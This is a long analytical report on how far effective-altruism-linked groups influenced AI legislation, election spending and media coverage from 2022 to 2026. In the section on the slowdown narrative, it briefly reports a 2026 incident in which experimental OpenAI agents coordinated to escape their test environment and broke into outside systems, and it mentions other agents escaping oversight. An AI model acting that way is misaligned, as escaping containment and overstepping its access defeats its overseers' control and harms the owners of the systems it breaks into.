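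Supporters of preemption failed again in December 2025, when they tried to add it to the defence bill. After the groups had beaten preemption in Congress, Trump signed an executive order with a weaker version. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states. Such an order does not cancel state laws by itself, but it can make states reluctant to pass or enforce them.

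The debate in Congress changed quickly during 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed draft AI legislation that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

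Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September as part of a large coalition. The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent experts to audit advanced models, and states to keep the right to pass stronger laws. By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws.

The coalition may have brought about this change, but Trahan's revised bill no longer has Obernolte's name on it, so she had less need to offer Republicans a single national standard. Democrats had also won the November elections and will take over Congress in January, so they can expect a better deal by waiting. Many of the letter's signatories, such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, have no obvious connection to effective altruism. Drafts of the FRONTIER Act written between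 July and December could show who asked for the change and when.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counts dozens of bills in Congress that would regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

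According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills deal seriously with the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They appear below beside the three demands in the September letter.

| Demand | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal standards | Yes | Yes, through licences | No |
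| Independent testing | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Stronger state laws survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But the Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of it, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would start 18 months after passage, so these measures would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

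Hashim and colleagues call the three bills "an immensely positive sign". They write for Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center, which Open Philanthropy has funded. This is therefore the opinion of people close to the movement, and it is harder to check than their description of what the bills would do.

The bills resemble what EA-linked groups had requested for years. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law included licences, independent audits, stricter liability and emergency powers. The resemblance does not prove that the Center, which has since closed, influenced the bills. Blumenthal and Sam Altman of OpenAI both proposed licences in 2023, and governments also license medicines and nuclear reactors, so legislators could have thought of licensing AI on their own.

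Events may have influenced Congress more than any lobbyist did. The September letter cites incidents over the summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, as well as several whistleblower accounts. Hashim and colleagues say that requiring approval before release would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does, and the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The administration mocks effective altruism but has adopted two of the movement's favourite ideas. The movement may deserve some credit for having those ideas ready, but officials probably did not adopt them to help it.

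Not everyone with ties to EA wanted the same law. Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bipartisan support has also been slow to arrive. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Three months later, the SAFE draft in the House was the only one of the three leading bills with a backer from each party.

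### Britain's AI institute

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models in April 2023. The taskforce's main aims at first were to build national expertise and help public services use the technology. The Center for AI Safety published its well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI at the end of May, so the statement cannot have prompted the taskforce's creation, but it may have helped change the taskforce's purpose.

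The taskforce's purpose changed quickly. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had just written an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused on dangerous capabilities. Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, and its early partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which Christiano's research centre had started. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that tests models for the government.

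People from the movement had wanted a government to create a body like this, and several of them helped to build it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had other reasons for backing it. He hoped to make Britain a centre of AI policy, and he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. Britain would probably have had some kind of AI body without the movement, but that body might have spent more on helping hospitals use AI and less on testing whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

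Britain's AI Safety Institute has outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI. It continued after the change of government in 2024, though ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and narrowed its work to security and crime. It can examine models but cannot stop a company from releasing one.

British groups have also tried to influence American policy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz complains that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute with EA funding, had lobbied American officials and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco. FedScoop reports that the other host was the British government's institute. Cruz wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether the Centre had registered as a foreign agent. His letter shows that the Centre had reached American officials,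 but it is not evidence that the Centre broke the law or changed a policy.

### How strong is the evidence in each case?

In the table, "documented" means records or the participants' own accounts link a group to the wording or the decision. "Plausible" means a group had access and got something it wanted, but other explanations fit about as well. "Weak" means little beyond timing or shared opinions supports the claim. The ratings cover groups with at least one tie to EA, and RAND.

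| Case | Result | Influence on the content | Influence on the result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, 2022 | In force from October 2022 | Plausible | Weak | Both parties already wanted to restrict China |
| US executive order, 2023 | Cancelled in 2025 | Documented for Section 4 | Weak | The White House wanted an order anyway |
| Britain's taskforce and institute, 2023 | Still operating, with a narrower task | Plausible | Weak | Sunak's own ambitions |
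| SB 1047, 2024 | Passed, then vetoed | Documented | Plausible for passage; the veto was a defeat | Wiener's skill and a friendly legislature |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Left out of the defence bill | Weak | None, because it failed | Banks's own views on China |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 | Does not apply | Weak | Governors, child-protection groups and musicians |
| SB 53, 2025 | Law | Documented | Plausible | Newsom's expert group and the low cost to companies |
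| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Law, much diluted | Plausible | Plausible | Its sponsors' own views and California's example |
| State laws in the FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Stronger state laws spared, but no vote yet | Plausible | Too early to say | The elections and the loss of a Republican partner |
| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act, 2026 | Not passed | Plausible | Too early to say | AI incidents and public alarm |

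## What did election money achieve?

AI safety groups and their allies outspent the AI industry in the 2026 congressional elections. Nearly all the candidates they attacked in November lost, but a national swing to the Democrats explains those results much better than either side's spending does, and safety groups lost the race they spent the most on. There is stronger evidence that each side's spending provoked the other to spend more, and that the industry failed to frighten candidates away from AI regulation.

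### A $10 million defeat in Oregon

Sam Bankman-Fried paid for the first big attempt to put an effective altruist in Congress. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th District, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million supporting him, or roughly $800 for each of the 13,000 or so votes he received. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won with about 37% and now holds the seat.

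The money probably made Flynn a contender, because few voters had heard of him before the advertisements began. It also became an issue in the race. When the Democrats' main super PAC for House elections added about $1 million for Flynn, several of his rivals jointly condemned the spending. One race is not enough to tell whether he would have done better with less money and less attention.

FTX collapsed six months later. Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten post *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* that people linked to FTX had led the movement's early election work. He says the collapse destroyed what they had built and "poisoned the well" for anyone who wanted to try again.

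### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

The next big spender was Leading the Future, a group on the other side that launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single national AI law. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily against the industry's critics in 2024. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

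Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it. Leading the Future spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission, while Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Several smaller groups joined Public First's side. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, separates those mainly worried about catastrophe from "AI populists" who object to the industry's power.

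| Network | Main known donors | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | None known |
| Public First | Staff of Anthropic and other AI companies; its nonprofit arm | Some donors; its head also runs a group that Open Philanthropy has funded |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | None known |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | Some donors |
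| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and teachers' unions | None through its founders |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic party donors | None known |

Anthropic's gift to Public First Action can't be spent on elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, which corrected many newspapers' reports that the company was paying for Public First's super PACs. Dario Amodei did give the network $1 million of his own money. The restriction on the company's gift matters less than it seems to, because a 501(c)(4) may campaign only if campaigning is not its main activity. The more education money Public First Action has, the more of its other donors' money it can spend on elections. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

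### Which total to believe

The published totals differ mainly because they count different things. According to a tracker run by Molly White, an independent researcher, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The much larger total in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also includes cryptocurrency spending. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, in line with the tracker's figure.

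Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives another figure, more than $180 million. This is the total that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, whether or not the groups spent it. It includes Anthropic's money, which was not for elections.

| Total | Whose money | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $48 million, mid-October | Safety side | Spending by groups and individual donors |
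| $72.3 million, 6 November | Both sides | Spending by AI super PACs |
| $79 million, early November | Both sides | Spending by AI super PACs, from White's tracker |
| Over $180 million, September | AI companies, executives and investors | Gifts to political groups |
| $250 million, November | Crypto and AI | Spending by super PACs |

The $72.3 million figure is the most useful because Gage, who takes it from Transformer's tracker, splits it between the two sides. Safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, 59% more than the industry's $27.9 million. The trackers still differ on individual races. White's tracker shows AI groups spending $4.8 million on one Republican in South Carolina, while Transformer's shows $3.2 million.

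Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and Larsen's group probably account for about a third of the $44.4 million. Committees with some tie to effective altruism account for the rest, roughly $30 million, which is about as much as the industry spent. That sum still includes donations from AI researchers who may have no interest in the movement.

The industry could have spent far more. Some of Leading the Future's $125 million may have been pledges. Curi reported that Brockman later withdrew a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The network still had just over $20 million at the end of the elections.

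### The fight over Alex Bores

Public First and Leading the Future fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First spent a little over $13 million.

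*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that other safety donors brought the total for Bores to about $19 million. Larsen's super PAC spent nearly $2 million of that, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind another candidate, Micah Lasher. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in all, and the race was the most expensive House primary of the year.

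Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." But he had campaigned on AI safety himself, and he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

Although Bores lost, the safety groups therefore did not lose the vote they wanted in Congress. His victory would have given them a member who had already written an AI law, which would have been useful because few members know the subject well. Even so, the difference between Bores and Lasher seems unlikely to have been worth $19 million. Leading the Future got even less for its $8.1 million, unless its purpose was to warn other politicians.

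Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who now runs a technology trade group, thinks both sides mainly wanted to send a message. Leading the Future wanted to warn politicians that writing AI rules without the industry would make them a target. Public First wanted to show that it would protect them, and hoped to claim credit for electing a champion of regulation, but Bores lost. Lasher's promise also undermined Leading the Future's warning.

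### Winning 90% of the time

By July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 26 decided primaries, and Public First's had won 10 of 11, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The two networks want different laws, so these records are poor evidence that both were getting the policies they wanted.

A super PAC can get a record like that without changing any results. Suppose it backs 50 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money makes no difference, it should expect 50 winners out of 55, or 91%.

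Fairshake's 2026 results followed this pattern. It told reporters that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races where they were the favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in the autumn. White, in *Election results*, defines these as races that forecasters rate as a toss-up or as leaning to one side. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

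Money spent on safe seats can still buy access to legislators. Alexander imagines a legislator who has to vote on an obscure bill about toilets. Many people want to give advice, but the legislator first takes the call from the toilet makers who helped pay for the last campaign. If AI money works the same way, its effect will appear in meetings and amendments over the next two years, not in election results.

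A candidate who lost by four points might have lost by six without AI money, so losing a close race doesn't prove that the money did nothing. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without AI money, and nobody seems to have done this for 2026.

### The November results

Democrats won by a huge margin on 3 November. The next morning, Hashim (2026) expected them to end up with as many as 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

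The industry lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Groups on its side spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews by 46.7% to 51.1%. Leading the Future also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina. Gage concludes that the group lost every competitive general election it entered, but also lists its support for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won by only five points. Leading the Future won one of four competitive races if his is counted, and none of three if it is not.

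Public First's results were mixed and split along party lines. The table covers the general-election candidates Gage names for each network, except those Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

Party predicted the results better than network backing did. A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, while a guess that the safety side would always win would have been right for eight. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida, where the safety side's Public First spent $857,426 on the Republican Scott Singer and the industry's Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat Moskowitz, who won.

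Public First's most valuable winner may be Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two AI safety bills and will represent San Francisco in Congress. He was already a well-known state senator there, so he might well have won without the network's help. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican after Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent. Larsen's super PAC had earlier spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win the primary. Advertising can have more effect in primaries, because voters can't use party labels to choose between two Democrats.

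Gage reports that all six candidates opposed by the AI populist group Tomorrow Together lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance, another AI populist group, opposed in the general election. The two groups opposed ten people in total, because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing against the party.

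The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is the best evidence that a group's money may have changed a result, because a swing to the Democrats does not explain it. But it is only one race, and members of Congress can lose for many local reasons.

Some of these results, such as Husted's defeat, are weak evidence of what AI money achieved. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from taking Husted's seat. Tomorrow Together supplied a tiny share of the money on the other side. Gold (2026) reports in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that it spent $2.5 million on advertisements against Husted and a Kansas senator combined. White reports that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing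 money was crypto's spending in Ohio, so these totals are a poor measure of AI money's success.

Anger over data centres was another likely cause of the Republicans' losses. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks the anger helped Democrats to win. Voters who feared higher electricity bills did not need super PAC advertising to make them worry. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, think it is unclear how much AI affected the elections to Congress, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many people's votes. Both of these doubts appeared in publications that favour AI regulation and so had a reason to claim a larger effect.

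Safety groups certainly did not give Democrats control of the House. They backed the winning Democrat or opposed the losing Republican in about ten close House races. Even if they decided all ten, Democrats could still have had about 250 seats without them, and a majority is 218. Hashim now expects a strong AI law in early 2027, mainly because the majorities are so large. If Congress passes one, the groups will have a better claim to some of the credit through their drafting and lobbying than through their election advertisements.

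### Does the money backfire?

Some observers think industry money hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and used the super PACs' support against her. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto spending itself became an issue in the Illinois primaries in March. Juliana Stratton won the Democratic nomination for the Senate there, although Fairshake had spent more than $10 million against her.

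The South Carolina result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and Iowa, where AI groups spent little. Given those Republican losses, Graham would probably have struggled without the industry's help. Her nickname may have lost her votes, but nobody has shown that it lost her more votes than $4.8 million of advertising gained.

Bores was far from the front of a crowded field when Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025, and the attention helped his campaign, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). The day before the primary, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued that crypto's methods could not work for AI. Fairshake could attack crypto's critics without anyone asking why because few voters think about cryptocurrency,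 whereas many care about AI.

Bores lost the next day, so the attacks did not win him the race, and the $19 million of help he received could also explain his rise. If crypto money works because voters ignore crypto, as Piper suggests, it should also have kept working in November, but Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections. The swing against Republicans is a simpler explanation for both industries' losses.

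There is much better evidence that spending by one side prompts spending by the other. Public First was created to counter Leading the Future, and its organisers attribute their surge in donations to a backlash against the industry's attacks. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor from New York's EA community, started giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. Kovacevich thinks the industry was also reacting to its opponents, and doubts that it would have formed its super PAC if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws. Baumgartner's team found the same pattern in lobbying, where a well-funded campaign tends to provoke a well-funded response.

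Money from AI safety donors can embarrass a candidate too. Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires, and Flynn's rivals had made a similar complaint four years earlier.

### Has anyone been scared into silence?

A super PAC can lose most of its races and still succeed if other politicians keep quiet to avoid becoming its next target. The best precedent is the crypto super PAC Fairshake, which spent $10 million in 2024 on advertisements against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry running for the Senate in California. The advertisements attacked her on subjects other than crypto, and she came third. Porter might have lost anyway, but politicians noticed, and Congress later passed a major bill the industry wanted.

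Eliosoff feared that AI money would work the same way, but so far it doesn't seem to have. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found after the June primaries that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". Lasher made his promise on the night Bores lost. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches in November, and members of Congress have since proposed several strict bills.

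These examples cover only people who spoke, though, and nobody records the speeches that candidates decide not to give. Leading the Future supported more than 40 candidates, and some of them may have softened their views to win its help or avoid its attacks. Researchers could check by comparing what those candidates said about AI before and after August 2025, and then comparing them with similar candidates who got no money. It is fair to say that the threat failed to stop the movement for AI laws, but without such a study it is too early to say whether it frightened any candidates.

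### Is a direct donation worth more?

Some people in the movement think hard money does more per dollar than super PAC spending. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000 in total. The employees who gave had donated an average of more than $12,500 each, but a few very large givers raised that average, and the median donor had given $6,500. Bores and Wiener received the most, and staff of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours also gave to them.

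Direct donations can help a campaign more than super PAC spending. They let the campaign hire staff, hold rallies and control its own message, while a super PAC has to guess what the candidate needs. Broadcasters must also sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, but can charge super PACs more. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, says candidates usually want their own campaign fully funded before they get outside help.

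Legal limits keep direct donations small. Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 by the end of March, and Mission Local counted $86,000 from 16 OpenAI employees. The total of $272,000 is 1.4% of what super PACs spent for him. To take an illustrative figure, if a dollar donated directly were five times as effective as a super PAC dollar, these donations would have been worth about $1.4 million of super PAC spending. Direct donations could therefore be much better value and still have made little difference to this race.

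Alexander suggests a larger effort, in which a thousand effective altruists each give a candidate the full $7,000. But the candidate can spend only $3,500 of each gift on the primary, and has to return or redirect the rest if they lose it. The donors would therefore provide $3.5 million for a primary like Bores's. If a dollar given directly is worth five from a super PAC, that would equal $17.5 million of super PAC spending, almost as much as he got.

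Nobody has measured the real ratio between the effects of staff donations and super PAC spending. Of the two candidates who received the most from Anthropic's staff, one won and one lost. Super PACs also spent millions of dollars helping both, so their results cannot show which kind of money had more effect.

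## Did these organisations create public fear of AI?

Organisations with ties to effective altruism (EA) have helped to spread concern about AI, but they did not create it. They have paid reporters' salaries and helped AI workers publish a warning about their own industry. However, many Americans were worried before funders spent most of this money, and the sharpest recorded rise in concern followed the release of ChatGPT. People also worry about jobs and daily life at least as much as about extinction.

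In the boldest version of this claim, David Sacks says that people distrust AI because of a $1 billion plot by EA billionaires, not because AI threatens their jobs and privacy (Fortune, 2025). To prove this, he would have to show that the money paid for messages, that the messages reached people, and that they made those people more afraid of AI. There is good evidence for the first two points and very little for the third.

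### Paying reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which launched in 2022, runs the best-known scheme. Fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, according to the centre's *Fellowship*. Hosts have included TIME, Bloomberg and NBC News. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, puts the centre's income since 2022 at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn 8%.

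In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI privately complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell, and NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. Readers should have had that disclosure from the start. But the Institute's $150,000 is only 0.6% of Tarbell's income. Coefficient's share is a better reason for concern, because Tarbell could hardly survive without it.

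Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at three of the host companies told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. These statements address the concern that donors might give orders, but not the question of who applies, which also arises with Horizon's fellows.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accuses the donors of paying for stories that amplify their concerns. Fellows do write about AI's dangers, but so do unsponsored reporters. Tani, whose outlet briefly took a fellow but published none of their work, notes that some fellows' stories were positive about AI and some criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, but nobody seems to have done this.

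In a review that Manifund reproduces, even Zvi Mowshowitz, a friendly reviewer, wasn't sure that Tarbell's work needed more money or that the reporters needed fellowships, given that there is more technology reporting every day. If he is right, Tarbell mostly changes who writes about AI and how well they understand it.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose editors openly hold certain core views about AI, and Coefficient Giving pays most of the publication's costs, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*. In October 2026 Tarbell pledged $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027. The first grant, of $480,000, went to an NPR video podcast called "Machine Gods", according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026). A grant like this may threaten independence more than paying a junior reporter's salary does, because a whole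 programme could come to depend on its renewal.

AI companies pay newsrooms too. OpenAI has doubled its support for AI fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity. Werdmuller (2026) welcomes the deal in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*. Werdmuller hired two of the fellows at ProPublica and never felt any pressure to be less careful about AI. The scheme isn't a close match for Tarbell's, because its fellows tend to build tools. The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* (2026), for example, describes an engineer who helps small newsrooms produce better newspapers.

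The Lenfest Institute also owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, which published a long article in April 2026 about online influencers who warn of AI disaster. This links OpenAI's money to an article about OpenAI's critics, but the link is not evidence that OpenAI influenced the article.

### Eighty journalists

The New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (May 2026) claimed that the movement had placed more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms to spread its philosophy. The Post doesn't list the journalists or break down the total. It names three programmes: Tarbell, the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network and the Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence. The Post itself says that George Soros largely funds the second and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar funds the third, but it includes them because the Centre for Effective Altruism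 "endorses" both.

Tarbell says in its Manifund fundraising appeal that it has supported more than 50 journalists through fellowships, grants and residencies. Only 25 of them were early-career reporters placed in newsrooms. If the Post counted all 50, the other 30 or so of its 80 came from programmes that the movement doesn't run and isn't known to fund. The total also seems to cover several years, so far fewer would have been working at any one time.

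The Post has probably counted some of the movement's critics as its messengers, and the Pulitzer Center is an especially odd choice. The Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) complains that technology companies are capturing the media and pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". The nine new fellows include reporters from Malawi, Jordan and Indonesia who will investigate subjects such as surveillance and the building of data centres.

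A supporter's reply, *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, accepts that there might be 80 such journalists, depending on how one counts, but asks why it would matter. It argues that some journalists are vegetarians or Mormons and nobody is alarmed. This comparison is too kind to Tarbell, which is more like a vegetarian foundation that pays reporters to cover the meat industry, and readers would want to know about that. The reply's stronger point is that Tarbell's funding was already public.

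The Post's owner, News Corp, also has a commercial tie to OpenAI. In 2024 it signed a licensing deal that the Wall Street Journal, another News Corp paper, valued at more than $250 million over five years. This doesn't discredit the article, because two outlets that have hosted Tarbell fellows, TIME and The Verge, have similar ties. TIME signed a deal with OpenAI, as did The Verge's owner.

### An incident and an open letter

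Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to show a coordinated campaign. It appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by Peter Thiel. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government slowdown of AI, using three events in the summer of 2026.

The first event came on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents, more than 1,200 by Wang's count, had worked together to escape their test environment and had broken into outside systems. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident. The second event came on 28 July, when 1,300 employees of America's leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow the automation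 of AI development. The third was the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September.

Wang has some direct evidence of organisation, because the letter credits two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with "organizational support". But collecting 1,300 signatures requires some organisation, and the organisers disclosed who had helped.

The rest of the published case relies heavily on biography. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund before Hedley joined. These facts show that Hedley has long been close to the movement, but not that Longview or anybody else in it planned the letter.

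The links are weaker for Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler. He once worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls its founder a fellow effective altruist. But the institute belongs to "progress studies", a separate movement that generally wants technology to advance. Adler also donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from Public First Action. Anthropic supports Public First Action, but not for election work. Adler and Anthropic evidently want similar laws, but donating to the same side does not show that they have ever spoken.

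Connections like these are easy to find in a small field. Suppose 60% of AI safety groups have a grant from the same funder, and a reporter picks five groups that have never worked together. Any two have a 36% chance of sharing that funder. Five groups make ten pairs, so the reporter should expect to find three or four links, and will find more by checking past employers, forum accounts and political donations. These links would exist with or without a plot, so finding them is weak evidence of one.

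Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day that Lieu introduced his bill, and Wang also points out that both men had received donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so these donations come from employees and political action committees. Both men had other reasons to act. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, had been publicly worried about AI since early 2023, and Obernolte had released a draft of his bill in June, before anyone outside the companies knew about the incident.

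Calls for a slowdown also predated the incident. On 9 July, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. This fits Wang's suspicion that campaigners had their message ready, but campaigners usually do, just as fire safety groups have proposals ready before a fire. The escape was OpenAI's failure, which no safety group could have arranged, and OpenAI's president is a leading donor to the campaign against strict AI laws.

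### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote seven posts saying that neither company was acting responsibly. The posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier statement on resigning from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, an entry on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026). View counts don't measure how many people Coxon persuaded.

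Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and dislikes the movement's pessimism, thinks the public got the wrong story. His *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) reports that Coxon was a 2021 fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received EA grants. Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

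If this is right, Coxon was worried about AI before working at either company, and people who took the resignation for a sudden change of heart were mistaken. But he could have joined the industry with doubts and then seen things that confirmed them. Goertzel also infers that Coxon "probably" timed the resignation for maximum effect with the movement's help. None of the biographical facts supports that. By the account Goertzel repeats, Coxon left two months before some company shares would have become his, so if he was free to pick the date, he had a financial reason to wait.

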